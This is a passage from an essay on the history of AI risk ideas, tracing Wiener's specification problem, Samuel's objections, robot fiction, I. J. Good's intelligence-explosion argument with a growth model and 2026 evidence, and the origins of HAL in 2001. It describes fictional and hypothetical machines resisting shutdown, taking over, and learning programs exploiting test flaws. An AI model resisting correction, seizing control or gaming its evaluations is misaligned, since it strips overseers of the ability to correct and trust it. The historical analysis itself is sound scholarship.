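A million pounds is a crude way to represent the value of a son's life, but any very large number gives the same ranking. A machine that maximises money raised compares 0, 40, 60, 150 and 200, and chooses Herbert's death. It does so without malice, because the numbers it compares don't include the loss of his life. A machine that maximises the last column chooses to take in a lodger and ranks the death last.

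If the machine had known only the first three plans, it would have chosen the lodger under either objective. The Whites would have seen it behave sensibly and might have concluded that "raise as much money as you can" was a safe instruction. The instruction becomes dangerous only when the machine can find more plans. Wiener made this point in 1964, writing that a poor statement of human purposes had done little harm in the past because people lacked the technical means to carry it out fully.

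The obvious fix is to add a penalty for killing anyone. Any penalty above £50 rules out the accident, because it lowers the accident's score below the loan's 150. But the machine then chooses the loan, which leaves the family £30 worse off than doing nothing, because the score doesn't include the repayments. The Whites can add those too, but the two fixes only protect them from the mistakes they have thought of.

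Incomplete goals lead to disaster only if the machine can carry out a plan that scores well on what people wrote down and terribly on what they left out, so the example does not show that they always do. If the losses left out of the goal had been small, maximising money would have served the Whites quite well.

It also matters whether anyone sees the plan beforehand, because the Whites would have refused the accident at once. Wiener's remedies mostly relied on this kind of human check. People usually get what they want by comparing each intermediate result with what they expected and turning back if necessary, and Wiener wanted a person to keep doing this when a machine did the work. He said he would hate to ride in the first trial of a self-steering car unless it had a handle he could use to take over. For machine translation, he proposed that an expert translator correct the machine's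 work and teach it as a schoolteacher teaches a pupil. He had less faith in failsafe devices, which make equipment break down harmlessly, because an engineer can design one only for a danger that somebody has already recognised.

### Samuel's reply

Samuel objected to his checkers program being used as evidence for any of this. He replied in *Science* on 16 September 1960, and Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* quotes the central passage. He wrote that "a machine is not a genie", that it does not work by magic or have a will, and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, only what someone has put in comes out. Any intentions it seems to have, he argued, are the programmer's, "as specified in advance", or subsidiary ones derived from these by rules the programmer also supplied.

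The three-step argument holds even if machines have no will. The machine that let Herbert die followed a rule for picking the largest figure in a column, which required no will.

A program and its inputs determine what the machine does, so in one sense nothing comes out that nobody put in. But a programmer can put something in without knowing what will follow from it, just as a mathematician can write down a few axioms without knowing all the theorems. Wiener replied along these lines in 1964. He agreed that the designer had built in the program's intelligence but denied that the designer had foreseen all its habits. The history of Samuel's own program supports Wiener's view.

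Samuel's remark about intentions comes surprisingly close to agreeing with Wiener. He treats what the programmer intended and what the programmer specified as the same thing, whereas Wiener's warning is about cases where they differ. Mr White intended to be £200 better off with his family alive, but specified only the £200. Samuel's account also covers the accident, as a subsidiary intention that the machine derives from the one it was given.

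His objection to the passage about slaves is stronger, because Wiener did seem to credit machines with wishes that could conflict with their owners'. Wiener himself had also chosen the stories about magic, which made the problem easy to remember but let a critic dismiss it by pointing out that computers are not magical. Newspapers made matters worse by turning the dispute into one about machines taking over. Freethink reproduces a 1960 headline saying that IBM's experts saw no threat of electronic brains taking over "Man's World".

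The two men differed less about conquest than the headline suggests. In February 1964, U.S. News & World Report asked Wiener, in an interview titled *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, whether talk of robots taking over the earth was science fiction. He said that it was, unless people decided to "leave it all to 'Tin Mike'", his nickname for the machine. He added that if people let machines become smarter than they were, it would be suicide and not assassination. In his plainest statement of the specification problem, he said that anyone who programs a computer to win a war must check that the criterion of victory is what they really want and "not a formalization of what you want".

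Samuel never came to agree with Wiener. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In comments drafted for Wiener's biographer Pesi Masani, Samuel (1981) wrote of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and accused Wiener's followers of "flaying the computer for man's failings". He preferred an earlier paper in which Wiener had described the dangers of the machine as merely "our own stupidities and shortcomings" in material form. That description also fits the wish for £200 in "The Monkey's Paw", so by then Samuel's disagreement with Wiener was largely about whom to blame.

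Samuel also judged that Wiener's fears had turned out "largely unjustified". This is a reasonable description of the years up to 1981, but it is weak evidence against Wiener's argument, because hardly anyone in those years had given a learning machine an important goal without being able to interrupt it. Learning programs have since become common, and some have raised their scores by exploiting flaws in the tests that measure them.

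### Robots with faulty orders

Fiction writers were already writing about obedient machines while Wiener was still designing controls for guns. *Fictional Computers and Their Themes*, a survey of computer stories, lists the machine that becomes conscious and turns on its makers as an early theme. Isaac Asimov was tired of that plot and gave his robots three laws, which he first stated in full in "Runaround" (1942). A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First Law. It must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the first two laws.

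In "Runaround" two men on Mercury casually order a robot to fetch selenium from a pool that is dangerous to it. Because the robot was expensive, its makers have strengthened its Third Law, the rule that it must protect itself. It ends up circling the pool at the distance where the order and the Third Law balance. One of the men frees it by walking into danger, so that the First Law outweighs both. Asimov had imagined a fault in the laws' relative weights, which are much like the figures in the Whites' table. In a later story, "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), machines that run the world's economy conclude that they must stay in charge to protect humanity, and they quietly push their opponents out of positions of influence.

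Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), in which robots smother people with care, also deals with the problem of correcting machines. The robots' inventor, Sledge, has lived through a terrible war and wants to make machines that nobody can turn into weapons. *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes the directive he gives them, "to serve and obey and guard men from harm". He also protects their central brain against human tampering. When he sees what the directive has led to, he can't change the brain because the same protection keeps him out.

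Robert Sheckley's "Watchbird" (1953) adds the ability to learn. Flying machines patrol the country to prevent murder, stunning anyone about to commit one. They share what they learn, so their definition of murder keeps growing. They begin to protect animals from slaughter, and then stop surgeons from operating. Soon they are defending insects, plants and machines, and they refuse to let anyone switch them off, which they also count as murder. The manufacturers respond by building a faster machine that hunts the watchbirds and can also learn.

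By 1953, readers of American magazines had met every part of Wiener's problem except the emphasis on speed. Some had also met a warning he gave less often, that learning might change a machine's goal. But these stories gave no reason to expect the same outcome in general. Williamson can make Sledge's safeguard perfect because the plot requires it, whereas Wiener had to state the conditions under which nobody could correct a real machine and point to an existing program that already surprised its author.

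### What Wiener had read

Wiener was familiar with science fiction. According to the *Wiener, Norbert* entry in the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, he published two short stories, "The Brain" and "The Miracle of the Broom Closet", in *Technical Engineering News*, an MIT student magazine, in April 1952 under the name W. Norbert. An anthology reprinted the first in 1953, and *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction* reprinted the second in 1954. His novel *The Tempter* (1959), about an invention and the businessmen who exploit it, is not science fiction.

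Wiener, who had a story in that magazine, could easily have come across Asimov or Williamson, and "Runaround" and "With Folded Hands" both appeared before his 1949 essay. But the 1960 paper cites no science fiction except Butler. *God and Golem* names Čapek's *R.U.R.* as an example of the tireless subordinates that a certain kind of boss would like to have, but does not mention Asimov, Williamson or Sheckley. In those three writers' stories, the instruction that goes wrong is a safety measure, whereas the owners and generals in Wiener's examples want money, bottles or victory. None of his examples features an over-protective robot, which is the most distinctive thing in Williamson.

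Wiener's influence on fiction is easier to document than fiction's influence on him. The science fiction writer Frederik Pohl (1949) reviewed *Cybernetics* for the magazine *Super Science Stories*. Smith notes in *Late Great Engineers* that Robert Heinlein named a spaceship after Wiener in *Citizen of the Galaxy*. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction traces much of the vocabulary of Frank Herbert's novel *Destination: Void* (1966) to Wiener's *God and Golem*.

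It is harder to tell whether the fairy tales were a source of Wiener's idea or only an illustration of it, because he gave them some of the credit. He wrote that the stories we read as children teach a few simple truths, among them that a person with three wishes must be very careful what to wish for. His slip over the hundred pounds also suggests that fiction influenced him. Someone looking for a story to illustrate a finished argument would probably have had the book open, but Wiener seems to have been recalling one he had remembered, perhaps for decades. It may well have prepared him to notice that machines take instructions literally, when other engineers noticed only that they obeyed.

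The tale Wiener used could not have told him much about the machines. When Samuel's program showed that a machine could learn and still be literal, Wiener changed his argument but kept the same tale, which suggests that he based his beliefs on the engineering. Fiction therefore illustrated his warning about machines but was not its source. He probably did learn from stories, as most people do, the older and simpler idea that a servant who takes you at your word can ruin you. Nothing on record connects Asimov, Williamson or Sheckley with his warning, and the evidence best supports the view that they and Wiener reached the specification problem separately.

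## Machines that design better machines: I. J. Good

Samuel's program could get better at checkers but could not write a better checkers program. I. J. Good was a British statistician who had worked with Turing on German codes at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. He spent about twenty years asking what would happen once machines could design better machines, and concluded that there would be an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid growth in machine ability. Vernor Vinge later based his own forecast on this idea.

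People usually quote the argument from one paragraph of a 1965 paper. There, Good supports the idea of an intelligence explosion by citing three of his own works (references 22, 34 and 44): a 1951 book review, a lecture at IBM and a 1962 essay. He therefore cited no outside authority for the idea, but the three texts show how he developed it.

### From self-programming to a baby Newton

Good reviewed a book on computing by Douglas Hartree in a statistical journal, under the heading *Reviews of Statistical and Economic Books* (1951). Hartree, the first speaker in that year's BBC series, had left open whether future machines would think for themselves. Good replied that if they could, existing machines presumably could too, since they would only need a suitable program. He added that a machine would probably go from being a person's intellectual inferior to being their superior when it "could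 do its own programming".

He gave no reason for this, and he was thinking of a single machine with no successors. But he had already picked out programming as the most important ability a clever machine might have.

Good discussed machines that design better machines in a lecture he gave for IBM near New York in December 1958. *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959) is mostly about the perceptron, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's design for a machine, loosely modelled on nerve cells, that would learn to tell squares from circles. On the last page, Good supposes that engineers have built a good enough machine, perhaps for $100 million, and set it to design a better one. An "explosion" would then follow, and people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines.

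Good suspected that no mechanical brain would be much use until it was near a "critical size". If so, the world would go quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many superb ones. He favoured work on intelligent programs for ordinary computers because it would lengthen this transition and give people a chance to adapt. He guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, give or take a factor of one and a half, which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989.

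Earlier in the lecture, Good had defined learning in a way that leads naturally to self-improvement. An organisation with an aim learns if experience leads it to improve its procedure for reaching that aim. It changes that procedure by using another, which Good calls type II, and experience can improve that one too, "and so on". A machine with this second kind of learning would also improve how it learns, whereas Samuel's program had only the first kind.

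*The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) describes how engineers might build a machine that designs better machines. Good notes that a baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, of which only the last million or so produced anything human. He infers that the main difficulty is to build a machine with "the latent intelligence of a small lizard". At many times the expense, engineers could then probably match a baby, and for a small percentage more they could match the baby Newton. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

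The inference from evolution is weak because how long evolution took to make a step is a poor guide to how hard that step would be for an engineer. The inference from an ordinary baby to Newton is easier to accept, because Newton's brain was much like other people's, so whatever made him exceptional probably required little extra material.

### The argument of 1965

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, begins by claiming that the survival of humanity depends on building such a machine soon. He defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human in all intellectual activities. His argument then runs as follows:

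1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on.
5. So there would be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The third step follows from the first two. The fourth is also reasonable, because if people at the limit of their skill built the first ultraintelligent machine, a better designer should be able to build a better one, and the same reasoning applies to each successor.

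The fifth step doesn't follow. Each machine could improve on the last by a half, then a quarter, then an eighth of the first machine's ability, and so on. The improvements would never end, but no machine would ever be twice as good as the first. Good needs the further premise, which he does not state, that each improvement makes the next one no harder.

Good did defend the step that precedes his argument, from a machine of ordinary human ability to an ultraintelligent one. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build such a machine could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He quoted an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the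 world, and suggested valuing an ultraintelligent machine at a million times as much, or a "megakeynes". But he said the sign was uncertain, so the machine might be worth minus a megakeynes.

### How hard is the next improvement?

A simple equation makes the hidden premise exact. Let *I* be the ability of the best machine, starting at 1, and suppose that it does design work at a rate proportional to its ability. If each further unit of ability always takes the same amount of work, ability grows at the rate d*I*/d*t* = *kI*, where *t* is time and *k* is a constant that sets the overall speed. If the work changes as machines improve, the rate becomes

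d*I*/d*t* = *kI*^*p*

Each unit takes less work than the one before when *p* is above 1, and more when *p* is below 1. The hidden premise is therefore that *p* is at least 1. The table shows the results for three values of *p*.

| *p* | Work needed for each further unit | Ability at *t* = 0.9/*k* | Ability at *t* = 10/*k* | Time for each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Halves when ability doubles | 10 | No value: infinite at *t* = 1/*k* | Half the time of the last |
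| 1 | Stays the same | About 2.5 | About 22,000 | Same as the last |
| 0.5 | Rises with the square root of ability | About 2.1 | 36 | About 1.4 times the last |

At *t* = 0.9/*k* the curves for *p* = 1 and *p* = 0.5 are still so close that the usual errors in measuring ability would make them hard to tell apart. By *t* = 10/*k* one is about six hundred times as high as the other. An observer early in the process could therefore be badly wrong about how it would continue.

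No real machine becomes infinitely able, so the curve for *p* = 2 must stop being accurate before 1/*k*. The equation also reduces ability to a single number and assumes that design is the only bottleneck, although someone must still build the chips and run the experiments. Still, it shows that part of Good's conclusion holds under weaker assumptions than his. Even with *p* = 0.5, ability reaches 36 times its starting level and keeps rising, so machines would still far surpass people, though slowly enough for people to see it coming.

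The philosopher David Chalmers noticed the same gap in *The Singularity*. He credits Good with the basic argument and adds the explicit premise that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. This corresponds roughly to *p* = 1.

In 1962, Good had considered how the premise might fail in the endnotes to his essay. He wondered whether a brain above a certain size would have insurmountable problems of organisation, as businesses and countries can. He also passed on a colleague's warning that experiments on small artificial networks might be very misleading about large ones. An editor of the book added that some problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would make slow progress on them. The editor's example was psychical research, but drug trials would also illustrate the point. Good thought it "odds on"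 that machine intelligence had no ceiling. In 1965 he wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow and did not mention these doubts.

Good had also used "unquestionably" in 1962, but about something weaker, an explosive development in science. He defined "explosive" as far faster than any earlier development in a science, and a *p* of 0.5 could produce development that fast.

### Evidence from 2026

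The feedback can start only if machines do some of the work of improving machines, and by 2026 they did. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic was reporting on its own product in both cases, and it used its own models to make the ratings behind the second figure.

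*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes a less impressive outside test, in which AI agents were given research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. If machines speed up only the engineering, the rest of the work soon limits overall speed. A laboratory that spends half its time on programming would work only twice as fast if it got its programs instantly.

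Shrinking doubling times would be better evidence of a high *p*. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks the length of tasks that the best models complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. This apparent acceleration could have happened without any feedback, because companies were also spending far more on chips, which raises *k*. Anthropic later estimated a longer doubling time of roughly four months. Epoch AI, a research institute, found in a September 2026 analysis that the top score on its index of AI capabilities had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. A point on that index is not a fixed percentage gain in ability, so a steady rise doesn't settle the value of *p*.

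So the feedback has begun, but nobody has yet separated its effect from the effects of money and chips. New models also take months to build, so the work Claude led in August 2026 can hardly have affected the scores of models already on sale.

### Campbell, von Neumann and Turing

Fiction described machines that design better machines long before Good did. John W. Campbell, who later edited Asimov's robot stories, published "The Last Evolution" in 1932. In the story, invaders from space attack an Earth that people share with intelligent machines. The machines design better machines to fight the invaders, and eventually produce beings of pure force, which win the war after humanity has died out.

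In "The Machine" (1935), Campbell described a feedback loop of self-improvement. Scientists on another planet build machines that can think and set one of them the problem of making a better one. Its progress is slow at first but speeds up as it improves itself. Eventually it comes to Earth, where it looks after people so well that they forget how to do anything, and it leaves for their own good.

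Campbell's story offers a mechanism as well as an image, and the mechanism is surprisingly close to Good's. The equation also makes progress speed up as the machine improves, for any *p* above zero. Campbell gives no reason to expect this outside his story, whereas Good at least derives the first steps from a definition. But a reader of "The Machine" could have written much of the 1959 passage.

No record shows that Good had read either story, but his technical sources are easier to trace. In a 1948 lecture, the mathematician John von Neumann asked how complicated an automaton must be to build another as complicated as itself. Machine tools normally make things simpler than themselves. Von Neumann argued that this holds only below a certain level of complexity, and that above it automata could reproduce or even build something more complex. In lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949,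 he called this threshold a "critical size", above which the process could become "explosive", with each automaton producing others more complex "and of higher potentialities than itself" (quoted in Muehlhauser's timeline).

Good also used the terms "critical size" and "explosion" in 1959, and shared wording like this can suggest that one author knew the other's work. But the Illinois lectures weren't published until 1966. The 1948 lecture was in print from 1951, but Good mentions von Neumann for different work, on getting reliable results from unreliable parts.

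Both men could have taken the term "critical size" from nuclear physics, where a chain reaction dies out in a lump of uranium below that size and grows in a larger one. Turing had applied this idea to minds in his 1950 paper on thinking machines. He wrote that most minds are like a lump that is too small, because an idea put into them produces on average less than one idea in reply, while a few minds respond to one idea with a whole theory. He then asked whether someone could make a machine of the second kind. His paper is the best documented source for the term, since Good knew him well, begins the 1962 essay with the paper, and lists it first among his references.

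Other researchers came close to the idea. In 1952 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch described a machine that could assemble copies of itself and, because it could also learn, could make others "better adapted" to their environment. Good's 1959 references include two papers that McCulloch wrote with Walter Pitts. A researcher who already had the concept of a machine that could learn and build needed little more than a specialist's interest in programming to think of the intelligence explosion.

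### "Outside of science fiction"

Good wrote in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This condition is circular, because people could trust the machine's advice on controlling it only if they already had it under control.

He then remarked that it was curious "this point is made so seldom outside of science fiction", and that it was sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously. "This point" may mean the last invention, the need for control, or both, though the need for control is mentioned closer to the remark. On any of these readings, Good was saying that storytellers had made the point before most of his colleagues, which few other writers of technical warnings have 

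acknowledged.

As a claim about control, it leaves out some nonfiction. Wiener had warned about machines with the wrong purpose in *Science* in 1960, and Good, who had talked with Wiener about nerve networks, did not list him among his references. Good had also raised the matter himself at IBM, where he said that the explosion might bring either Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that it was important to "give them the aim of serving human beings". Robots have almost exactly that aim in Jack Williamson's 1947 story "With Folded Hands", and the results are miserable, so Good probably did not have the story in mind when he phrased his advice.

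Good may also have overestimated how much the story writers worried about control. *Fictional Computers and Their Themes* suggests that domination by machines may not have been their main concern, though the idea may still have disturbed the public.

The 1965 paper refers to one story, in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good does not name the story or its author, and his numbered references contain no fiction. He answers that even an egotistical machine could gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment. This works only if the machine regards the enlarged version as itself, which Good takes for granted.

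Good had already raised this objection in 1962, when he wrote that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself and gave much the same answer without mentioning a story. He may have had the story in mind then too, or he may have come across it later and recognised the problem. Either way, the story raised an objection to the intelligence explosion and did not support it.

Good later wrote more about the dangers in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), where he predicted an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades and proposed an association to deal with the dangers. He also considered the suggestion that people could simply pull the plug, and imagined a computer spreading propaganda against latter-day Luddites. Propaganda adds to the difficulty Wiener had raised about the off switch, because even people who noticed the danger in time might let the machine talk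 them out of acting.

They might also have good reasons to leave it on. In the 1962 essay, Good expects machines to cure so many diseases that overpopulation follows, and then to give political and economic advice on dealing with it. A country that switched the machines off would still be overpopulated and would no longer have their advice. Butler's scholar in *Erewhon* had described the same kind of dependence ninety years earlier.

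### Colossus and Guardian

Good may have influenced fiction in turn. In 1962 he hoped there would eventually be only one of these machines, under United Nations control. He thought that if America and Russia built the first two, the machines need not come into conflict. They would hold a "summit conference", possibly by satellite, and presumably decide to connect themselves into a single machine, which he called a possible route to world government.

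Four years later Dennis Feltham Jones published *Colossus*. In the novel, the United States gives a computer called Colossus control of its nuclear missiles, and Colossus discovers that the Soviet Union has a similar computer called Guardian. The machines demand a link, exchange knowledge faster than their makers can follow, and effectively become one machine. When the two governments cut the link, the machines use the missiles to get it back, and they end up ruling the world through blackmail.

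The likeness is specific, and Jones could have come across *The Scientist Speculates*, the collection for general readers in which Good's essay appeared. But no letter, interview or acknowledgement shows that he did. A reader commenting on Hackaday's *Computers of Fiction Colossus and Guardian* (2024) claims, without giving a source, that Jones was at Bletchley Park, where Good had worked and where the codebreakers had a machine called Colossus. Even if that is true, thousands of people worked there, and Good wrote the essay long after the war.

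The Cold War could also have given both men the idea. A story with one great machine on each side can continue in only a few ways: the machines fight, one of them wins, or they come to terms. In 1963 the two governments set up a direct teleprinter line between Washington and Moscow, so Jones had a real link to copy. Hipple finds in *Encounters with Emergent Deities* that serious forecasts of artificial intelligence in the mid-twentieth century led to more emphasis on the subject in popular stories. This makes it more plausible that Good influenced Jones, but doesn't show that he did.

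The novel came up again in technical discussion when *Controlling Super-Intelligent Machines* (1991), an article in the magazine of Canada's artificial intelligence association, used *Colossus* as a plausible example of a machine whose plans displease its creators. An online essay on the 1970 film version, also called *Colossus*, calls its warning obvious and implausible and says that such a machine would hardly have seemed near at the time. It did seem near to Good, who had already advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey* and who published his own forecast the year *Colossus* was released.

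Campbell described the intelligence explosion more than twenty years before Good, but Good most probably reached the idea independently. Turing's paper and his own work on learning gave him enough to start from, and his 1965 argument doesn't depend on fiction. Good acknowledged that science fiction had already made the point about control, but his reasoning there doesn't depend on fiction either, so fiction served to illustrate the point and perhaps to prompt it. It remains unproven whether Jones took his joined machines from Good.

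## The making of HAL in 2001: A Space Odyssey

"We are badly in need of a mad computer expert", Stanley Kubrick wrote in a memo on 22 September 1965 to Roger Caras, the vice-president of his production company. He wanted advice on dialogue and jargon for the computer scenes in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, from someone who had an eye on the future and was not a "stick-in-the-mud". He asked whether IBM could lend him someone part-time from its staff in England. BFI's *Stanley Kubrick seeks 'mad computer expert'* reproduces the memo.

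In the finished film, a computer called HAL 9000 runs a spaceship on its way to Jupiter. It talks in a calm, friendly voice and kills four of the five men on board. Michigan Public's *'Open the pod bay door, HAL'* (2023), an article on how AI became a film villain, says HAL shocked audiences who were used to robots with more brawn than brain. Because so many people know the film, any later warning about a computer that resists being switched off can sound as if it came from there. But Kubrick consulted I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher at MIT, so some ideas that researchers seem to have taken from the film may have come from researchers in the first place.

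### What Kubrick's papers show

*What was HAL?* (Abrams, 2017) uses Kubrick's archive to study the character. The dates it gives let readers ask who could have influenced what.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 1964 | Kubrick and the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke meet and begin work on the story |
| 6 July 1965 | First full screenplay, in which the computer is called Athena |
| 20 August 1965 | An adviser mentions "major plot changes" and asks for a simpler computer design from IBM |
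| 22 September 1965 | Kubrick asks for a "mad computer expert" |
| 4 October 1965 | Kubrick says that he plans to change the name Athena |
| October 1965 to February 1966 | Drafts and notes describe a neurotic computer that feels anger and guilt |
| December 1965 to July 1966 | Shooting |
| 31 August 1966 | Kubrick asks whether IBM knows about the "psychotic computer" |
| April 1968 | The film opens |
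| July 1968 | Clarke's novel appears |

In an interview quoted in Infostory's *2001* (2018), Clarke recalled that HAL "developed slowly" and was at one time going to have a female voice. HAL's breakdown seems to have entered the script within a few months of the memo, so an expert who arrived that autumn could have suggested it. Abrams does not mention anyone IBM sent in reply.

### IBM's part

IBM mostly contributed hardware. According to Abrams, it supplied equipment, including a typewriter terminal, and helped with the flat electronic newspaper that the astronauts read at meals. Kubrick rejected IBM's elaborate design for Athena, and his scientific adviser, the space engineer Frederick Ordway, asked for a simpler computer room with devices the actors could use on camera.

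Kubrick asked about the psychotic computer after he had finished shooting, telling Caras that he didn't want IBM to feel swindled. Caras answered that he had explained "the change in the script" to the company some time before, and had now told its head of public relations that HAL causes human deaths. IBM had no objection as long as nobody associated its name with the failure. The company is very unlikely to have proposed the murders, since Caras had to tell it about them.

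Clarke always denied that the computer's name was a joke at IBM's expense, though people often take it as one because each letter of HAL comes just before the corresponding letter of IBM. In a passage quoted in Far Out's *The "embarrassing" coincidence surrounding IBM, HAL, and Stanley Kubrick*, he wrote that IBM had given them a good deal of help and that they would have changed the name if they had noticed. Abrams quotes the writer Leonard Wheat, who put the odds against a coincidence at 8,788 to 1. Wheat apparently took the 17,576 possible combinations of three letters and divided by two, because both HAL and JCN are one step away from IBM. That calculation treats the letters as chosen at random, but Kubrick and Clarke needed a short name that an actor could say in conversation, and few combinations will do.

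### Minsky's three days

Minsky described his part in the film in a 2011 filmed interview, published as Web of Stories' *Advising Stanley Kubrick on 2001*. Kubrick came to ask him about computer graphics, which he hoped to use for much of the film, but eventually decided that animators could do better by hand. Kubrick had also become interested in artificial intelligence, and he invited Minsky to the studio. He asked whether computers would be able to speak coherently by 2001. Minsky recalled answering that their voices would be very good but that he doubted they would understand much of what they said.

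Jeremy Bernstein's 1966 profile of Kubrick in *The New Yorker* gives a more encouraging answer. In the passage about Minsky, which Afflictor reprints, Kubrick wanted to know whether the things he was planning to have his computers do were likely by 2001, and "was pleased to find out that they were". Minsky may have improved his forecast in retrospect, since he was speaking 45 years later and knew how things had turned out. Or Kubrick may have heard what he hoped to hear. Either way, Kubrick already had plans for the computer and was asking an expert to check them.

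If Minsky's memory is right, he could hardly have helped with HAL's motive. He said in another part of the Web of Stories interview that Kubrick would not tell him the plot, so he knew little about HAL except that the film would have an intelligent machine in it. Minsky (2011), in *I created part of 2001*, did claim one design, the mechanical hands of the ship's small pods. He recalled sketching them, probably on the back of an envelope, and seeing Kubrick build exactly those. He said the whole visit lasted about three days.

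David Stork, who made a television documentary about HAL, gives Minsky more credit and thinks nobody except Kubrick and Clarke had more influence on the film's vision of computing. Stork also repeats a story that a wrench falling from the rotating spaceship set nearly killed Minsky at the studio in Borehamwood. If the story is true, Minsky's visit can't have been long before shooting began in December 1965, and by then Kubrick was probably already writing about a neurotic computer.

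### Good at Borehamwood

An archivist at Virginia Tech, where Good taught from 1967, wrote that HAL "presumably owed much to the mind of Jack Good". This is an inference, because the records show that Good advised Kubrick but not what advice he gave.

Sources disagree on when and where I. J. Good advised Kubrick. Virginia Tech's *In Memoriam* (2009) says he went to Hollywood in 1967, but Banks's *A Conversation with I. J. Good* includes a photograph of him with Ordway at the Borehamwood studio, taken during production. Good worked in and near Oxford from 1964 to 1967, so Borehamwood would have been an easy trip. The date matters more than the place because, if he first met Kubrick in 1967, the actors had finished their scenes with HAL months earlier, and he could have affected only the editing, the narration or the novel.

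*Good IJ Vitae* (Virginia Tech, 2004), I. J. Good's own record of his career, lists a few weeks of consulting for IBM and his rediscovery of irrational numbers at age nine, but not his consulting on *2001*. He doesn't seem to have considered his work on the film major.

The best evidence of Good's influence is in the novel. To explain how HAL can think, Clarke wrote that Minsky and Good had shown in the 1980s how to generate neural networks automatically, so that engineers could grow an artificial brain much as a human brain develops. IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good* also notes that Clarke named the two men. The reference fits Good's own work. Good told Banks that he had based his 1965 paper on artificial neural networks, which he thought were as likely as programming to produce an intelligent machine. Clarke could have learned this from the paper or from Good himself.

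HAL has little to do with that paper's main argument, however. It does not design better machines or start an intelligence explosion. It belongs to a standard series of computers, has a twin on Earth, and wrongly predicts that a part will fail. If Kubrick had based HAL mainly on Good's ideas, he would surely have included the intelligence explosion, the most striking of them.

Abrams mentions neither Good nor Minsky, and he treats HAL as largely Kubrick's creation. He thinks Kubrick wrote most of the screenplay of late 1965 and early 1966 alone. He interprets HAL partly as a stereotype of the Jewish American mother, who fusses over the crew's meals and spies on them out of anxiety, and partly as a reference to IBM's business with Nazi Germany. His account is only weak evidence against the claim for Good, because a scholar interested in those questions might not have listed the computer scientists.

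The song HAL sings as Bowman disconnects it has a clearer technical source. In the early 1960s, engineers at Bell Laboratories programmed an IBM computer to sing "Daisy Bell", and Clarke heard it on a visit. The choice of song is too specific to have come just from thinking about dangerous computers. No similarly specific detail connects HAL's crimes with a laboratory.

### Why HAL kills

In the film, HAL reports that a part of the ship's antenna is about to fail. The astronauts Dave Bowman and Frank Poole find nothing wrong with the part, and HAL's twin computer on Earth concludes that HAL has made an error. Bowman and Poole shut themselves in a pod to discuss disconnecting HAL, but it reads their lips through the window. HAL kills Poole while he is outside the ship, then cuts off the life support of three crewmen in hibernation. It refuses to let Bowman back into the ship, saying the mission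 is too important to let him jeopardise it.

Bowman gets in anyway and disconnects HAL. He then learns from a recorded message that the crew are following a signal sent towards Jupiter by an object buried on the moon, and that only HAL had known this during the voyage. The film leaves it unclear whether the secret had anything to do with the killings. HAL might have been defending itself or the mission, or it might have malfunctioned.

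Kubrick seems to have wanted to leave much of the film unexplained. According to Abrams, he worked on a voiceover narration throughout 1967 and then removed it, along with most of the explanatory scenes. He told *Playboy* that he did not want to "spell out a verbal road map" for viewers. But in an interview published in 1970, he told the critic Joseph Gelmis that HAL had suffered an emotional crisis because it could not accept evidence of its own fallibility.

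Clarke's novel gives a different reason. HAL's makers designed it to give its crew accurate information, but its superiors then ordered it to hide the purpose of the voyage from Bowman and Poole. The conflict wears HAL down, and it begins to make mistakes, including the false report about the antenna. These mistakes lead Mission Control to suggest disconnecting it. Because HAL has never slept, it does not know that it could wake up again, and it believes disconnection is death. It decides to defend itself and continue the mission alone, as its orders for an extreme emergency allow.

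In the novel, Clarke says HAL "had been living a lie". Abrams quotes the phrase as a hint about the computer's sexuality, but it refers to the secret HAL is keeping. The 1984 sequel, *2010*, brought Clarke's explanation into the films. In one of its scenes, described in USC's *2001*, HAL's creator complains that the computer was "told to lie by people who find it easy to lie".

The novel therefore explains why HAL kills, while the film only shows it. Some parts of the explanation would worry an engineer, because people do give machines conflicting instructions, and separate departments may do so without noticing. But the conflict alone would not have led HAL to kill anyone. The explanation also depends on HAL feeling something like guilt and fearing death, and Clarke gives no reason why computers in general would.

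### Where the motive came from

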